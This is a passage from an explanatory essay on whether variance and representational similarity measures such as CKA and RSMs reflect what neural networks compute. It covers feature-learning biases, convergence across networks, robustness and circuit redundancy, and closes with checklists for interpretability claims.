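These simulations concern possible solutions. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied what training produces. They trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry. The hard one was whether four other entries contained an odd number of ones. (Lampinen and colleagues call these properties features, a word that here means the activity of a single neuron.)

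The networks learned both properties, with perfect accuracy on new lists, and the output layer computed each as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. Yet in that hidden layer, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy property, and almost no trace of the hard one. Someone who saw only this plot would conclude that the network does something very simple.

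Variance need not reflect importance, because rescaling a ReLU neuron changes how much its activity varies but not the output. In these networks, the easy property explains more of the variance than the hard one, partly because the network learns it first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard property first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The other cause is that a network can compute a hard property in several ways. It can compute XOR, for instance, as "either but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The intermediate steps differ, so part of the activity that serves the hard property doesn't follow the property itself. To capture all of it, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance the 16 possible patterns of the four entries explained together. When they used this measure and trained the hard property first, the gap disappeared.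 The method requires knowing in advance which inputs matter.

This complicates comparisons between networks, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain for neuroscientists in *Representation biases*. The RSM of a network that had learned both an easy and a hard task was very similar to those of networks that had learned only the easy task, and very different from those of networks that had learned only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

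That result undermines a common way of judging models of the brain. Researchers often predict one animal's neural activity from another's and treat the score as a "noise ceiling", the best that any model could achieve. But some of the activity they fail to predict may be real computation that the animals carry out in incompatible ways. A model could then reach the ceiling and still be unable to do the hard part of the task, as happened here with the networks trained on easy tasks.

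Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so every intermediate step looks meaningless to anyone without the key. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a system can therefore compute systematically without any hidden activity that a simple decoder could read. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and similar limits may push brains and trained networks towards more readable activity.

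The networks that learned the two properties were small, but Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks. Vision networks provide more direct evidence. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared 19 vision models using nine measures of representational similarity and ten measures of behaviour, and found that some widely used similarity measures may not track behaviour. *Representation can dissociate from function and behaviour in task-optimised vision networks* (Theiss, Fausten and Wichmann, 2026) argues for the dissociation described in its title. Theiss and colleagues say their theory of equivalent networks helps to explain both.

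### Evidence that trained networks converge

Separately trained networks nevertheless often resemble each other. The best-known statement of this is the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). According to *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025), Huh and colleagues found that different models' representations are converging, especially as models get larger or learn several tasks. Klabunde and colleagues also cite work in which researchers joined the first part of one network to the last part of another through a simple transformation, with little loss of accuracy. Nelson and colleagues likewise measured partial agreement between retrained networks.

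*The Performance Cost of Representational Misalignment* goes beyond correlation by reporting on more than 60 large vision models whose training encouraged or discouraged similarity to a reference, such as a pretrained network or brain responses. Models trained to be as dissimilar as possible performed worse at their task. This is good evidence that having to learn dissimilarity alongside a task harms a network's performance. But a dissimilar network need not perform worse, because adding neurons with readout weights of 0 can change a ReLU network's similarity to a reference without affecting its performance.

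Some of the reported convergence may come from the measure. According to *Dogs aren't Cars*, CKA mixes two things: whether networks agree on categories, and whether they agree on individual images. If the images span many categories, the first dominates. Suppose two networks represent two dogs and two cars by two neurons each:

| Image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
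| Dog 2 | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Car 1 | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| Car 2 | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) |

The first neuron separates dogs from cars in both networks. The second pairs the first dog with the first car in network A, but with the second car in network B. CKA between the two networks is 0.99. If we subtract each category's average, which leaves only the second neuron, CKA falls to 0. *Dogs aren't Cars* also reports that the lowest-capacity models in its comparison had the highest CKA, not the family that recent work had proposed as the leading candidate for universality.

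Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for why networks converge on similar representations. The similarity may come mainly from easy properties, which dominate every layer whether or not they matter most. Or real constraints may limit what networks learn, such as which solutions are efficient to compute or which ones gradient descent reaches. A high overall similarity score is consistent with both explanations.

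### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Cao and Yamins attribute convergence to the difficulty of the task. They propose that harder functions allow fewer implementations, an idea known as the contravariance principle. If they are right, neuroscientists should test their models on hard tasks, since a model that succeeds at one would almost have to resemble the brain.

The argument has some merit for networks of a fixed size. A ReLU network with one input needs at least one hidden neuron for each corner of its graph. A network with ten hidden neurons therefore has none to spare if its function has ten corners, but up to six if it has four. Those spare neurons can add almost any other features to the hidden layer.

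But a network with 16 hidden neurons can compute the harder function and again have six more than it needs. This illustrates the objection by Theiss and colleagues that networks are usually larger for harder tasks.

A defender of the principle could answer that training does not find these solutions, even though they are possible. Theiss and colleagues leave room for this answer, since their objection applies only when nothing else constrains the implementation. But the principle then becomes a claim about training as well as the difficulty of the function, and researchers can test it only on trained networks.

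The small networks of Lampinen and colleagues are evidence against that version, because those trained on the same hard tasks were less alike than contravariance would suggest. But counting the 1s in a list is an unusual kind of hard task, and these networks also had more neurons than they needed. The result is a counterexample to a general rule and only limited evidence about networks that learn to recognise objects or predict text.

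### Robust networks with similar layers and different answers

Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks trained for the same task become highly similar if they are adversarially robust. A network is adversarially robust if its answers stay the same under small changes to an image that are chosen to do the most harm. These changes are a form of input noise, so equivalent networks are equally robust to them. Requiring robustness therefore can't rule out some equivalent versions and keep others. If robust networks do have more similar layers, either robust training leads to more similar functions or it happens to favour certain equivalent versions.

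Klabunde and colleagues tested the proposal again on image classifiers of several architectures, using three datasets and four measures of similarity. On ImageNet, the large dataset that Jones and colleagues had used, they confirmed with all four measures that the last hidden layers become more similar as robustness increases. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, three of the four measures showed no significant relation.

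The more robust two networks were, the less often they chose the same category for an ordinary image. For the most robust ImageNet networks, three of the four measures gave a higher similarity on images where the networks disagreed than on images where they agreed.

Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer, which turns the hidden activity into a choice of category. They replaced that layer and trained only the new one on ImageNet. The networks then agreed more often than before, and more often than ordinary networks do, apart from pairs that included one small, inaccurate network. The new layers were less accurate than the old ones, so inaccuracy can't be the main reason for the earlier disagreement, even though robust networks are usually less accurate and wrong answers leave more room for disagreement.

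These large trained networks have similar hidden layers but compute different functions, like the $|x|$ network and its altered readout. This also shows that the information two layers share is of limited use for predicting what the networks compute from it.

### How many explanations fit one network?

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that can reproduce some behaviour on its own. A single network can contain more than one circuit for the same behaviour, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found by listing every candidate in very small networks.

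Redundancy can allow more than one circuit to explain the same behavior. Suppose two hidden neurons both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the network outputs "positive" whenever their sum is above zero. Either neuron alone gives the same answers, so each is a complete circuit. Silencing either one changes no answer, so a researcher who silences neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The ambiguity disappears if the circuit must reproduce the exact sum, because both neurons are then necessary.

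Lampinen and colleagues describe another limit of interventions. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on with tools such as regression or principal components, which are biased towards properties with high variance. A strong intervention can also mask other parts of the network's contributions to the same behaviour. An experiment can thus show that one mechanism matters without showing that it is the only one.

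Two of the XOR networks from the earlier experiment compute the same function, $|x_2-x_1|-1$, everywhere on the square whose corners are the four training points, but their hidden representations differ. In one network, each hidden neuron is active on just one of the two points with label 1. In the other, one neuron is active on just one of those points, while the second is active on every training point except the other point with label 1, so its inactivity identifies that point. "One detector for each positive case" therefore correctly explains the first network but not the second.

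The evidence on larger networks is mixed. Klabunde and colleagues cite studies in which networks with the same behaviour implement it differently. They also cite attention heads that do the same specific job in many language models, and processes that recur in some classes of model for certain tasks. These findings are compatible, since a network can share some parts with most others and have other parts of its own.

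### Which claims an equivalent network refutes

Whether this undermines an explanation depends on whether the explanation is about one network or every network with the same function. Silencing the second neuron of the usual $|x|$ network turns its output for −2 into 0, so that neuron supplies the answer for negative numbers. This is true of that network however other networks compute $|x|$. The claim that every network with this function has a neuron that is active for all negative numbers and no others is false, because the earlier version without $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has no such neuron. Every ReLU network with one hidden layer that computes $|x|$ does, however, have a neuron with its crease at zero, which is a weaker claim.

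Much of the debate about convergence concerns a claim between these two, about the networks that a certain kind of training tends to produce. Researchers can't refute that claim by building an equivalent network by hand, or establish it by explaining one trained network.

| Claim about | Does an equivalent network refute it? | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This network | No | Interventions on this network |
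| Networks trained in this way | Only if training produces such networks often | Many separately trained networks |
| Every network with this function | Yes, a single one is enough | A proof for a stated class of networks |

Before making a claim about how one network works, it is worth running these checks:

1. Change the hidden activity and observe the output. Being able to decode a property isn't enough. In the experiment with 32 zeros and ones, a linear decoder could read the easy property with at least 98% accuracy from a network that had not been trained at all.
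2. Measure a neuron's contribution to the output instead of its activity. For a ReLU neuron, use the product $pr$ from the section on small weights, which rescaling doesn't change, and add up the readouts of duplicate neurons first.
3. List everything the network can do, remove the parts that the explanation mentions, and test each ability again. Any ability that survives depends on something else. This is the best protection against missing a property with low variance.
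4. After finding one circuit, disable it and search for another. Try weak interventions as well as strong ones, and silence neurons in pairs as well as singly.

A claim about the function, or about similarity between networks or brains, needs different checks:

1. Say on which inputs the functions must agree, how closely, and which architectures and widths the claim covers.
2. Apply exact changes to the network, such as rescaling some neurons or adding neurons with readout 0, and repeat the measurement. Suppose that one model matches a brain area with a score of 0.5 and another with 0.4. If rescaling alone moves the first model's score between 0.3 and 0.6, the difference is no evidence that its function is closer to the brain's.
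3. Include controls that should score badly: an untrained network, and one that has learned only the easiest part of the task. If they score nearly as well as the full model, the score mostly reflects what all of them share.
4. Run regressions in both directions, on inputs that played no part in the fit. For RSMs and CKA, repeat the comparison within each category.
5. Retrain from different starting weights, at several widths, and with and without weight decay. A result that holds across these networks supports a claim about training. To extend it to every network with the function, one still needs a theorem that covers the architecture.
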